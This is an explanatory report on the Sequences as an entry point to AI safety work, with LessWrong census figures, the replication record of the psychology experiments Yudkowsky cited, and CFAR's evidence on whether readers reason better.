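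The bigger problem is that people who choose to fill in a census may differ from other users. In 2024, 27% of respondents said that LessWrong had put at least one of their posts on its front page. Screwtape did not believe that this was true of LessWrong users in general, and attributed the figure to the kind of person who takes surveys. The share who had read all or nearly all the essays was about ten percentage points higher in 2022 than in 2016, after the number of respondents had fallen from 3,083 to 186. Screwtape guessed that fewer people had noticed the later census, and that those who did were unusually keen. But about 42% of respondents in 2023 had never posted or commented, so the sample was not made up only of regulars.

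Even a complete survey of LessWrong users would show only what share of them had read the Sequences, not what share of AI safety workers had started with them. The claim that the essays were a common way into the field depends on the second share, which can't be inferred from the first. In 2024, 62 respondents, or about 24%, counted themselves as members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 chose "sorta". The totals for each question do not show whether these people had read more of the essays than the other respondents, or had read them before becoming interested in AI.

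#### The lessons readers remembered

Screwtape also asked, in a write-in question, which lesson respondents valued most. In 2022 the most frequent answers, with eight mentions each, were conservation of expected evidence and "making beliefs pay rent", the rule that a belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences and not others. In 2023 Screwtape asked which lesson respondents had most absorbed and used most often. "Making beliefs pay rent" came up 14 times, as did "I notice I am confused", a reminder to treat surprise as a sign that something one believes is false.

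No lesson that more than one person named in either year was about AI. In 2023 Screwtape asked for a lesson "from Rationality", which would have discouraged people from naming an argument about AI, and most respondents skipped the question or gave an answer that nobody else gave. Still, the popular answers come from the early essays on belief and evidence, so someone who stopped reading early in the 2015 book would already have seen several of them.

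*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) announced another census, which Screwtape ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Screwtape planned to publish an analysis in late January. LessWrong's *Surveys* index includes posts from as recently as mid-February 2026 but no results from this census.

### When the essays were a standard way in

The evidence is best for people influenced between about 2015 and 2018, when Rose thinks most of the effects in the Open Philanthropy survey took place. In that period, Yudkowsky's writing was one of a handful of major influences on people entering longtermist work through the networks that Open Philanthropy knew. It is fair to call his writing "standard" in the sense that a newcomer would often meet people it had shaped. But friends and relatives introduced more people to the ideas than any one text did, so the word is too strong if it means that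 most people started with his work.

The essays were probably more important in earlier years, but the evidence is indirect. Rose and Zabel looked for people who had recently come to notice, so their survey tends to miss anyone already established by 2017. A larger share of long-standing LessWrong users had come through HPMOR, and before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, beginners had little else to read. Someone who became worried about AI in 2010 would have had difficulty avoiding Yudkowsky. The field's earliest members therefore probably read the essays heavily, though this is inferred from what was available. The early LessWrong surveys do little to confirm it, because they sampled the site's own users, who are the people most likely to have read the essays.

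The surveys provide little evidence about people who first encountered these ideas after 2018. Open Philanthropy found that two to four years tended to pass between a person's first contact with the ideas and the point when an adviser might recommend that person. A survey held in 2020 would therefore have missed most people who first heard about AI risk in 2018 or later. The EA Survey has a similar delay. A commenter who appears to have worked on it told Rose that only about 20% of its respondents employed at effective altruist organisations had joined the movement after 2017. People who have entered since then could choose from courses, fellowships and a much larger popular literature. The later censuses reached only those who also used LessWrong.

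Some people still come to AI risk through LessWrong and the Sequences. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, a LessWrong discussion page, Santiago Cifuentes reports starting a research fellowship in November 2025 to study which AI agents contain models of the world. Cifuentes had been reading LessWrong since 2023, having found it while looking for material on rationality, and describes the Sequences as "quite revealing".

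## The essays on bias and the experiments they cite

Yudkowsky often supports a point about human error with a psychology experiment. He wrote most of the essays that do so in 2007 and 2008, a few years before the replication crisis, when psychologists began repeating famous experiments with larger samples and found that many of the results did not replicate. *Reversals in psychology* (2020), a blogger's list of findings that later research undermined, reports that only 40% to 65% of classic results in social psychology replicated, even when any statistically significant result in the same direction counted as a success. Effects that did replicate were on average half as large as first reported.

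Other collections of experiments did better. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an online survey of the problem, mentions that 10 of 13 famous psychology results replicated in the first Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same experiments. Because replication rates differ this much, the reliability of the essays depends on which experiments Yudkowsky chose.

### What the 2015 book cites

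Several of the best-known failures are missing from the book's bibliography, which the website Read the Sequences reproduces. It lists nothing by John Bargh, known for the claim that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age ("elderly priming"), or by Roy Baumeister, who argued that willpower runs down with use ("ego depletion"). Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison study are also missing.

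All four lines of work were in print by 2007, so Yudkowsky could have used them, but he drew more on research about judgment, in which people estimate a number or choose between descriptions. The bibliography includes at least five chapters from a 2002 anthology of that research, *Heuristics and Biases*. Such experiments are cheap to repeat, and other psychologists had already repeated many of them. Yudkowsky was also lucky, since nobody knew in 2007 which results would fail to replicate.

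The bibliography has weak spots. About a dozen entries are studies of the advantages of being good-looking, many of them small and old, and several others are unpublished manuscripts. One entry is an article by the marketing researcher Brian Wansink. *Reversals in psychology* reports that critics later found fatal errors in 50 papers from his laboratory. The book leaves out nearly half of the original posts, so its bibliography may not include every experiment they cite.

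Other LessWrong writers did use the kind of priming research that later failed to replicate. The site's *Replication Crisis* page acknowledges that early posts referred to priming, and it lists Scott Alexander's "Never Leave Your Room" from March 2009 among related posts. A newcomer who read widely on the site in its first years would have come across more doubtful psychology than someone who read only Yudkowsky's book.

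### Estimates and plans

Yudkowsky's essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* opens with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded the study of heuristics and biases. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. They then asked for an exact estimate. The median was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, so a number they knew to be irrelevant had pulled their estimates toward it.

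The essay reports that students who saw the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median guess of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in reverse order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. It also reports a similar result from Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, who asked people when Einstein first visited the United States and found that an absurd anchor such as the year 1215 affected answers as much as a plausible one such as 1905.

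Anchoring has held up very well. The first Many Labs project tested it with four questions of this kind and found large effects on all of them. A teacher who commented on *Anchoring and Adjustment* reported that the United Nations question also works in class, though with smaller effects than Tversky and Kahneman found.

But the explanation has changed. Yudkowsky first wrote that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible number, so they stop too soon. A commenter told him he was "a few years behind on this research". According to the newer account, considering whether the answer might be 65% brings to mind facts that would make 65% plausible, and people then base their own estimate on those facts. People do adjust when they supply their own starting point. For example, when asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they may start at 212°F, the figure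 for sea level, and work downward. Rewards and warnings make people adjust further then, but have little effect when an experimenter supplies the anchor.

In his essay on anchoring, Yudkowsky tells readers to notice when they are adjusting a figure, which may help with anchors they thought of themselves. He also suggests dwelling on an anchor in the opposite direction. Mussweiler, Strack and a colleague reduced anchoring by telling people which opposing considerations to think about, but they did not test whether people who had learned the general strategy could apply it alone.

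#### Priming

About a month later, in *Priming and Contamination*, Yudkowsky adopted the newer explanation of anchoring. The essay is about how priming affects word recognition, not the kind of priming that is supposed to make people walk slowly. In some of the experiments it describes, people recognise "drink" as a word more quickly after seeing "water". In another, people who had considered whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 5°C were quicker to recognise "cold" and "snow", while those who had considered 20°C were quicker with "hot" and "sun".

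Semantic priming, in which people recognise a word slightly faster after seeing a related one, is well established. LessWrong's *Priming* page says only that the replication crisis hit the priming literature heavily, so a reader could wrongly reject these experiments too. The problem with Yudkowsky's essay is that it goes far beyond them. He concludes that an idea in someone's head primes whatever agrees with it and so sustains itself, and that after one quick flash "the bottom line is already decided". Slightly faster word recognition is poor evidence for that. One reader complained that he had overdramatised the finding, and another asked why an idea would not also prime the arguments against it. The reply, which used the German temperatures as its example, was that the brain primes compatible information much more strongly.

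The essay also cites Wansink's article as evidence that signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" make shoppers buy more. The errors found in other work from his laboratory do not show that this article, which he wrote with two others, is wrong, but they make it unsafe to rely on without independent confirmation. The other evidence for anchoring is sufficient without it.

#### The planning fallacy

In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes students who predicted when they would finish an academic project. Each student gave three dates, which they thought they had a 50%, 75%, and 99% chance of meeting. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second, and 45% by the third.

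The research began with *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. The paper's explanation is that people imagine the plan going ahead and ignore how long similar work took them before. In one study, 37 psychology students expected to take 34 days on average to finish a thesis and actually took 55. Their average estimate was 49 days even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible.

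Thirty-seven students is a small sample, but researchers have found the same optimism among students in Canada and Japan. Large transport projects also tend to cost 20% to 45% more than planned. Those overruns are weaker evidence of honest misjudgment, because people who want approval for a railway, unlike the students, have a reason to quote a low price.

#### The 2-4-6 task

In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt sure, they announced what they thought the rule was. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two", tried 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, heard "yes" each time, and announced a wrong answer. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only about one in five people got it right on their first announcement.

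Someone who suspected "even numbers increasing by two" needed to try 1-2-3, which fits Wason's rule but not the guess. Yudkowsky uses the task to teach readers to look for cases where their theory predicts a "no". People in later experiments also tended to test cases that fit their guess, although rewording the task can make people much more successful.

### What people believe and how groups behave

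Yudkowsky also drew on work by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues to ask whether people can understand a statement without believing it. In a 1993 experiment, they had participants read crime reports that marked false statements in red, and then recommend a prison sentence. The false statements made the crime seem worse for some participants and less serious for others. Half of the participants also had to watch for certain digits while they read. The false statements hardly affected participants who read without distraction, but among distracted readers, those who saw the damaging falsehoods recommended sentences nearly twice as long as the others did.

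Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, and need further effort to reject it. Many of the statements in his experiments were uninformative if false. When psychologists later used statements whose falsehood was informative in itself, distracted people could often avoid believing them. Distraction can still make people worse at discarding falsehoods, but the claim that belief always comes first is now doubtful.

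#### Conformity and bystanders

Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. When they did, about a third of the participants' answers were also wrong, and about three-quarters of the participants went along with the group at least once. When one other person gave the right answer, participants conformed far less.

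The book's bibliography includes a 1996 review by Rod Bond and Peter Smith of 133 experiments modelled on Asch's. They found conformity in many countries, but it had declined in American studies since the 1950s. Asch's percentages therefore describe his own participants better than a group today. His finding that a single ally helps people dissent matters more to Yudkowsky, who wanted readers to be willing to be the first to disagree.

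Bibb Latané and John Darley studied bystanders by letting smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. When someone was alone, they reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of cases. If the three had each decided independently, with the same 75% chance of acting, the probability that at least one would report it would have been

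1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%.

The presence of others must therefore have made each person much less likely to act. Latané and Darley thought people look to others to judge whether something is an emergency, and everyone sees calm faces. They also thought people feel less responsible when someone else could help.

A 2011 analysis that combined experiments with more than 7,000 participants confirmed bystander apathy, the tendency of people to help less when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. A later study of street fights recorded by security cameras in three countries found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten fights, and that someone was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

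#### Robbers Cave

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups, and had the groups compete for prizes. The groups called each other names, burned flags and raided cabins. The researchers later gave the groups problems they could solve only together, and the hostility subsided. Yudkowsky used the experiment to show how easily people split into "us" and "them".

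*Reversals in psychology* finds no good evidence in the camp experiment that violent tribalism arises on its own. The experimenters orchestrated the conflict, had no control group, and left out of their account two other studies they had run with negative results. The staff were in effect a third group, with the power to show the boys what behaviour was acceptable. The experiment shows that adults can provoke children into fighting, but not what the boys would have done if left alone.

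In experiments, people favour their own group even when they belong to it for a trivial reason, such as preferring one painter to another. They usually do this by awarding the group a little more money. These results support a milder version of Yudkowsky's lesson and provide little evidence about raids.

#### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group in the Chicago area whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. According to their account, members who had previously avoided publicity began seeking converts after the flood failed to arrive. Festinger argued that being wrong caused the members discomfort, which he called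 "cognitive dissonance", and that they eased it by persuading others to agree with them.

In November 2025 a user posted a link on LessWrong to a new paper, "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'". In it, Thomas Kelly uses newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims are false. In his account, the group was already looking for converts before the prophecy failed, but it broke up soon afterwards and Martin recanted. He also argues that the researchers interfered with the group, for example by inventing messages from the spirit world.

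Nobody can repeat a study of one group in 1954, so ordinary replication projects could not have uncovered this. *Reversals in psychology* does not mention the book. If Kelly is right about the documents, the most famous example of people becoming more convinced after being proved wrong is not a real example. Cognitive dissonance has other experimental support, which needs separate assessment.

### Gigerenzer's objection

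An experiment can also mislead even when its result replicates. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases are reasonable answers to confusing questions. His best-known target is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman used to demonstrate the "conjunction fallacy".

They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of undergraduates chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable. For any two claims A and B,

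P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is never greater than 1. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people were judging how closely Linda resembled each description. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Yudkowsky reports that when a separate group rated this resemblance, their ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with judgments of probability. He also writes that the fallacy is probably the most questioned bias ever introduced and therefore "now ranks among the best replicated".

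#### What did people think the question meant?

People may have understood the question differently from the experimenters. On a mailing list in August 2006, Richard Loosemore suggested that "Linda is a bank teller", next to the other option, sounds like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller would be sensible. Yudkowsky (2006) called this an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday".

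His confidence was mostly justified. Tversky and Kahneman had also tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half the participants still preferred the longer description. In another experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities. Neither group saw the other's question, so a contrast between the two could not have misled anyone.

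Gigerenzer also argues that the word "probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that do not follow the mathematical rule, and he and his colleagues found that many participants understood it that way. He also questions whether probability applies to a single person. Statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency would not assign a probability to Linda being a bank teller, because she either is one or is not. Someone who accepts that definition has to reject both the experiment and Yudkowsky's broader teaching that readers should give probabilities to single events, including events that have never happened.

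#### Counting instead of estimating

Gigerenzer also held that the errors shrink or vanish when people are asked for counts instead of probabilities. People are much less likely to rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported a large reduction in 1983, with a question about age and heart attacks.

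The two sides disagreed about why counting helps. Gigerenzer's explanation was that human minds evolved to handle frequencies, while Kahneman's was that counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported an "adversarial collaboration" in which Kahneman designed experiments with Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer. They write in the introduction to *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* that they disagreed when they began and still did. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008) reported five further experiments comparing the two explanations in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure*.

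The same dispute reached LessWrong. *So You Think You're a Bayesian* presented Gigerenzer's case that the errors are an artefact of how the brain stores information. After reading Kahneman's reply and some later experiments, one participant conceded that people are not "natural frequentists" and that counts seem to help by showing which group contains the other, but did not consider the matter completely settled. *The Conjunction Fallacy Does Not Exist* rejected the research altogether, and critics responded by citing Yudkowsky's essay on the controversy.

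Collins, who reviews the debate in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme and agrees that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses. He is much less sympathetic to the attempt to overturn the original findings. That seems right, because people's answers to the original question are still wrong even if a better question helps them answer correctly.

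Yudkowsky had already used Gigerenzer's discovery in his tutorial on Bayes' theorem. Stating its breast cancer problem in counts tripled the share of doctors who solved it, but more than half still got it wrong. Real forecasting questions also rarely come with counts, so people have to do the conversion themselves.

#### The oiled birds

The objection that an effect may not be an error applies more strongly to *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay from May 2007. Yudkowsky describes a survey that asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people imagine a single exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Another is that they pay enough to feel they have done their duty.

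Most of the other studies he cites found some response to scale, though usually a small one. Residents of four western US states would pay 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated water about 600 times, people would pay about four times as much to remove it. But the bird survey is not the only study to find no response at all. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene also found none when they varied the number of lives saved by a factor of 10. Exxon commissioned the bird survey after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it had a financial interest in showing that the public's stated values for wildlife were unreliable.

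Yudkowsky treats the flat response as a mistake. A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can keep increasing a donation in proportion to the number of birds. A person who would pay $100 to save 10 swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, and each additional dollar is a greater sacrifice as their savings shrink. They might instead decide what a fair share would be if many others contributed. No individual in the bird survey gave inconsistent answers, because each group saw only one number.

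These points show that payments need not rise in proportion to the number of birds. But they give a donor with a fixed budget no reason to ignore that one charity saves a hundred times as many birds as another for the same money. Yudkowsky's advice to look at the zeroes is sound in that case, even if the bird survey is a poor measure of how badly people reason.

The way people approach the 2-4-6 task can be defended on similar grounds. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit a hypothesis is often a good strategy. A doctor who suspects that a rare infection causes a symptom learns more by examining people who have the infection than by examining random healthy people. The strategy fails in Wason's task because his rule is much broader than the guesses people tend to make after seeing 2-4-6. Scientists sometimes face problems of that kind, but the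 experiment does not show how often.

### Which lessons depended on the failed results

The table sorts the experiments by how well their results have held up and gives the lesson Yudkowsky drew from each. "Shrank" also covers results that hold under fewer conditions than he or the original researchers claimed.

| Outcome | Experiment | Later evidence | Yudkowsky's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Anchoring | Large effects in Many Labs; a different explanation for most cases | Distrust an estimate that began from someone else's number |
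| Held | Semantic priming | Well established for recognising words | Ideas bring agreeing ideas to mind, which goes beyond the experiments |
| Held | Linda problem | Often repeated; weaker with counts | Added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable |
| Held | Planning fallacy | Similar results for other tasks and countries | Predict from how long similar work took |
| Held | 2-4-6 task | Often repeated; the strategy can be sensible elsewhere | Look for tests that could prove a theory wrong |
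| Shrank | Oiled birds | Most of the other studies he cites found some response to scale | Compare numbers, not feelings |
| Shrank | Gilbert on belief | Depends on the kind of statement | Be careful what one reads while distracted |
| Shrank | Asch on conformity | Less conformity in later American studies | One dissenter makes it easier for others to dissent |
| Shrank | Bystander apathy | Weaker in dangerous emergencies | Ask one particular person for help |
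| Failed | Robbers Cave | Experimenters orchestrated the conflict | People quickly form hostile groups |
| Failed | *When Prophecy Fails* | Archives contradict the published account | Groups can come out of a failed belief more convinced |

The two studies that did not hold up, Robbers Cave and *When Prophecy Fails*, are both about groups. The experiments on individual judgment did better, which fits the higher replication rate that *Reversals in psychology* reports for cognitive psychology. Yudkowsky uses the two group studies in a part of the second book that explains how a group devoted to an idea can turn into something like a cult. He meant it partly as a warning to his own readers, so the least reliable evidence in these essays concerns a danger that LessWrong itself faced.

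The warning about failed prophecies can still hold without Festinger's theory of dissonance. In "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky suggested instead that when events embarrass a group, its doubters leave first. Suppose that five members are 90% sure of a doctrine and five are 50% sure, so the average is 70%. A failed prediction makes each of them 10 points less sure, and the five doubters then leave. The remaining members are each 80% sure, so the group's average has gone up even though every member has become less confident.

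Yudkowsky offered this mechanism to explain something researchers had supposedly observed, but his leading example may not have happened. The mechanism is possible whatever happened in Chicago, but it is now best treated as a hypothesis about groups that needs better examples.

No experiment in the table would refute the lessons that census respondents named most often. Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem, and "Making beliefs pay rent" and "I notice I am confused" are rules for thinking. A failed replication can remove a reason for thinking that people need such rules, but most of the evidence that people make errors of judgment has held up. None of these experiments settles whether reading about those errors helps anyone avoid them.

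### The missing audit

LessWrong users were discussing unreliable research before most of the public had heard of the replication crisis. In "I Defy the Data!" (August 2007), Yudkowsky argued that people should be free to disbelieve a surprising experiment until others repeat it. A 2009 post listed on LessWrong's *Replication Crisis* page calls parapsychology "the control group for science", because it produces positive results by standard methods even if the phenomena it studies do not exist. In March 2012, another user linked to failed replications of elderly priming.

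The LessWrong community paid less attention to the experiments in its own introductory reading. When an amateur researcher in theoretical psychology asked on LessWrong which studies mattered most to the rationalist worldview, one commenter replied that the Sequences "uncritically repeat" Kahneman's claims, and that nobody in the community had since cared enough to write a summary of what to believe. Another commenter had proposed checking every scientific citation in the essays and had built some basic infrastructure, but no one had offered to help. That commenter blamed laziness and added that some citations were "quite problematic" even apart from replication.

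Others thought the work would matter less than this suggested. One said that most rationalists do not base their reasoning on academic papers, and that CFAR had kept or dropped techniques based on how well they worked in its classes. The commenter also cited the community's tolerance of "fake frameworks", ways of thinking that people use because they are helpful, without claiming they are true. The critic found the defence "awfully convenient". Yudkowsky had presented the experiments as facts and asked readers to change their minds because of them.

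The critic has the better argument about the essays. Someone can use a planning technique without knowing whether the original experiment replicated, but the usefulness of the Robbers Cave story doesn't make it evidence about human nature. The defence works better as an explanation of why nobody checked the experiments. People who relied on the techniques, or had moved on to AI, had little to gain from spending months tracing old papers, although one commenter thought a capable volunteer could get a grant to do it.

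Without an audit, newcomers have to find the problems themselves. *Priming and Contamination* was still on reading-group lists in June 2026, and it still cites Wansink's research on shop signs without a warning. In the comments, there is a question about whether the experiments replicated and a passage from Wikipedia that distinguishes semantic priming from the kinds that failed to replicate.

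## Whether readers reason better

Yudkowsky doubted that learning about biases is enough to make anyone think better. In his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to her own opinions too, but she replied that it was great and that she would use it all the time.

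Yudkowsky had a similar experience after telling an acquaintance that clever people are good at arguing against whatever they dislike. The next time they disagreed, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to a flaw in anything he had said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that someone can use against any claim, true or false.

Yudkowsky decided never to mention overconfidence to an audience before explaining motivated scepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. The 2015 collection departs from that order by opening with cognitive bias and leaving the warning about motivated scepticism until its second book.

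### The study behind the warning

Yudkowsky based the warning on *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), in which the political scientists Taber and Lodge reported two experiments on how people judge arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective, participants with strong opinions rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent more time attacking the other side's arguments, and chose to read sources they expected to agree with. Reading a balanced set of arguments left them further apart than before. All of these effects were stronger among participants who knew more about politics, which Taber and Lodge called the sophistication effect.

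The participants who knew a lot about politics had more facts to argue with, but they had not studied biases in reasoning. Yudkowsky's claim that people can also use a list of biases as ammunition is plausible, but he supports it only with stories about people he had met.

Later researchers questioned the sophistication effect. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* points out that most experiments do not separate loyalty to a political group from beliefs a person already holds. Someone who thinks gun bans do not reduce crime has a reason to doubt a study that finds they do, whatever their party. When the researchers separated the two, more sophisticated people were no more swayed by political identity than others, but relied more on their earlier beliefs.

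Pennycook (2022) also found that stronger political motives did not increase polarisation among more sophisticated people. In a Western European experiment on immigration policy, the 746 participants were worse at interpreting figures that went against their politics, but those who were good with numbers were not more polarised. The researchers had planned for a considerably larger sample, so they could have missed a modest effect.

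The evidence that political bias is worse in clever people is now weak. Yudkowsky's warning does not depend on that claim, because he was worried about people defending whatever they already believed, for any reason. The newer research partly supports that concern, although relying on earlier beliefs is not a mistake when a person has good grounds for them.

In 2012, Richard West and colleagues reported a result closer to the story about Yudkowsky's mother. People who did better on tests of thinking ability were more inclined to believe they were less biased than others. They generally did no better than anyone else on tests of those biases.

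### The 2012 survey

The best direct evidence about readers comes from five questions that CFAR, the workshop organisation, added to LessWrong's 2012 survey. About 1,100 people answered at least one. CFAR scored the strength of respondents' ties to the site based on how much of the Sequences they had read, how they used the site, how long they had been in the community, their karma (points awarded by other users) and whether they attended meetups. It then compared the third of respondents with the strongest ties to the third with the weakest.

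In one question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is not enough information, since they don't know whether Anne is married.

Another question was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were girls. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger about 25.

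| Question and favoured answer | Earlier studies | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George: yes | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Two hospitals: the smaller one | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $55 today or $75 in 60 days: wait | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Three migraine drugs: the most effective one | no figure | 44% | 57% |

The differences on the first two questions are large, and intelligence does not seem to explain them. When CFAR adjusted for respondents' self-reported test scores, the gap on the Jack and Anne question shrank only from 27 percentage points to 24, and the gap on the hospital question from 18 to 16. But about a quarter of respondents reported no score, and the rest may have exaggerated theirs.

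The drug question is harder to interpret. In it, a patient has 100 migraines a year. Drug A prevents 70 for $350 a year, drug B prevents 50 for $100, and drug C prevents 40 for $100. Drug C is a decoy that is plainly worse than B and tends to make B look more attractive. But several respondents chose between A and B by calculating that A's 20 extra prevented migraines cost $12.50 each, which seemed cheap. CFAR could not tell whether they had resisted the decoy or just done the arithmetic, because it did not ask a second group to choose between A and B alone.

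The fifth question tested whether a random three-digit number would anchor respondents' guesses of the height in feet of the tallest redwood. Among the 578 Americans, each increase of 100 in the random number raised the guess by an average of 14 feet, only about half the effect found in earlier experiments with openly random numbers. The increase was 17 feet among Americans with the strongest ties and 9 feet among those with the weakest, a difference small enough to be chance. Many respondents must have recognised the trick, but those most likely to have read Yudkowsky's essay on anchoring were no better at resisting it.

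CFAR also reported results by how much of the Sequences people had read. On the four questions in the table, respondents who had read nearly all the essays gave the favoured answer 75% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had read less than a quarter and 57% for those who had never heard of them. The 11-point gap between the first two groups is less than half a question out of four.

Nobody had tested these people before they read the essays, so the survey can't show that reading caused even this difference. CFAR acknowledged that LessWrong might attract people who already reason well, or might teach them to recognise standard trick questions. CFAR had tried to choose biases that the site had not discussed in detail, but some respondents had seen the questions before. Keen users may also have spent longer on the survey. One user checked this by counting blank answers and found that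 people who got the Jack and Anne question right had skipped about one fewer question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A commenter who had met many LessWrong users doubted that the questions measured anything important. The commenter said that some of them were impressively rational in daily life but about as many were "terribly irrational", and expected the irrational ones to pass the test easily because they were good at looking smart.

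#### Later censuses

Screwtape, who organises the LessWrong census, wants to use it as an annual evaluation of whether the community's techniques work. Before the December 2025 census, Screwtape argued that if rationality is a real skill, experienced practitioners should beat newcomers by a margin obvious on a chart. People who come for the community and take no interest in the techniques could serve as an "odd control group", but because they chose not to study the techniques, they may also differ in other ways from those who did.

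The census also includes a question on calibration that changes from year to year. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. A single question cannot show whether an individual is well calibrated, because one answer is either right or wrong. It is also unreliable for a group, since one widely shared misconception can make everyone look overconfident. A proper test would need dozens of questions for each person, and even then, as with the 2012 survey, it would be hard to tell what people had learned from what they were like when they arrived.

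### CFAR's workshops

CFAR could avoid part of this problem by testing people before it taught them. For its *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR invited everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete a survey about a week before the workshop and again about a year later. Participants reported some improvement, including in conscientiousness, a personality trait that covers self-discipline and being organised.

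There was no comparison group of similar people who had not attended a workshop. CFAR acknowledged that participants might have improved over the year anyway. It also discussed regression to the mean, in which people who sign up when their lives are going unusually badly tend to report better results a year later whatever they are taught. A rise in conscientiousness, even if the workshop caused it, is not evidence of better judgment.

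CFAR had already tried a stronger design in summer 2012, when it admitted some workshop applicants at random. It surveyed both the accepted and rejected applicants before the workshops and again about a year later, and asked their friends to rate them. Interviewers also scored how well applicants reasoned about intellectual topics, but CFAR dropped this measure because the scores were too unreliable. The experiment was too small to detect a realistic effect, and CFAR had still not published the results when it released the later study. After a reader said this made the new data harder to trust, CFAR staff acknowledged that not publishing the results had been a mistake.

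A CFAR researcher who signed as Dan later explained that CFAR kept collecting similar surveys and analysed them in large batches, because a single workshop has too few participants to distinguish a real change from noise. Larger batches make the average more precise, but the surveys still lacked a comparison group.

A year after attending the workshop, one participant, Kuhn, doubted that it had led to much better reasoning, except perhaps by providing more time, energy and motivation for difficult thinking. Kuhn also wished there had been more support for practising the material afterwards.

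### Training that researchers have tested

There is better evidence for other kinds of training. Between 2011 and 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran forecasting tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start from the record of similar cases and to revise their estimates when news arrived.

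They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Volunteers who took the course had scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. A 10% improvement would reduce an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. This is a modest gain, but it is a large return on an hour of study, and because the assignment was random, it can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to take the course.

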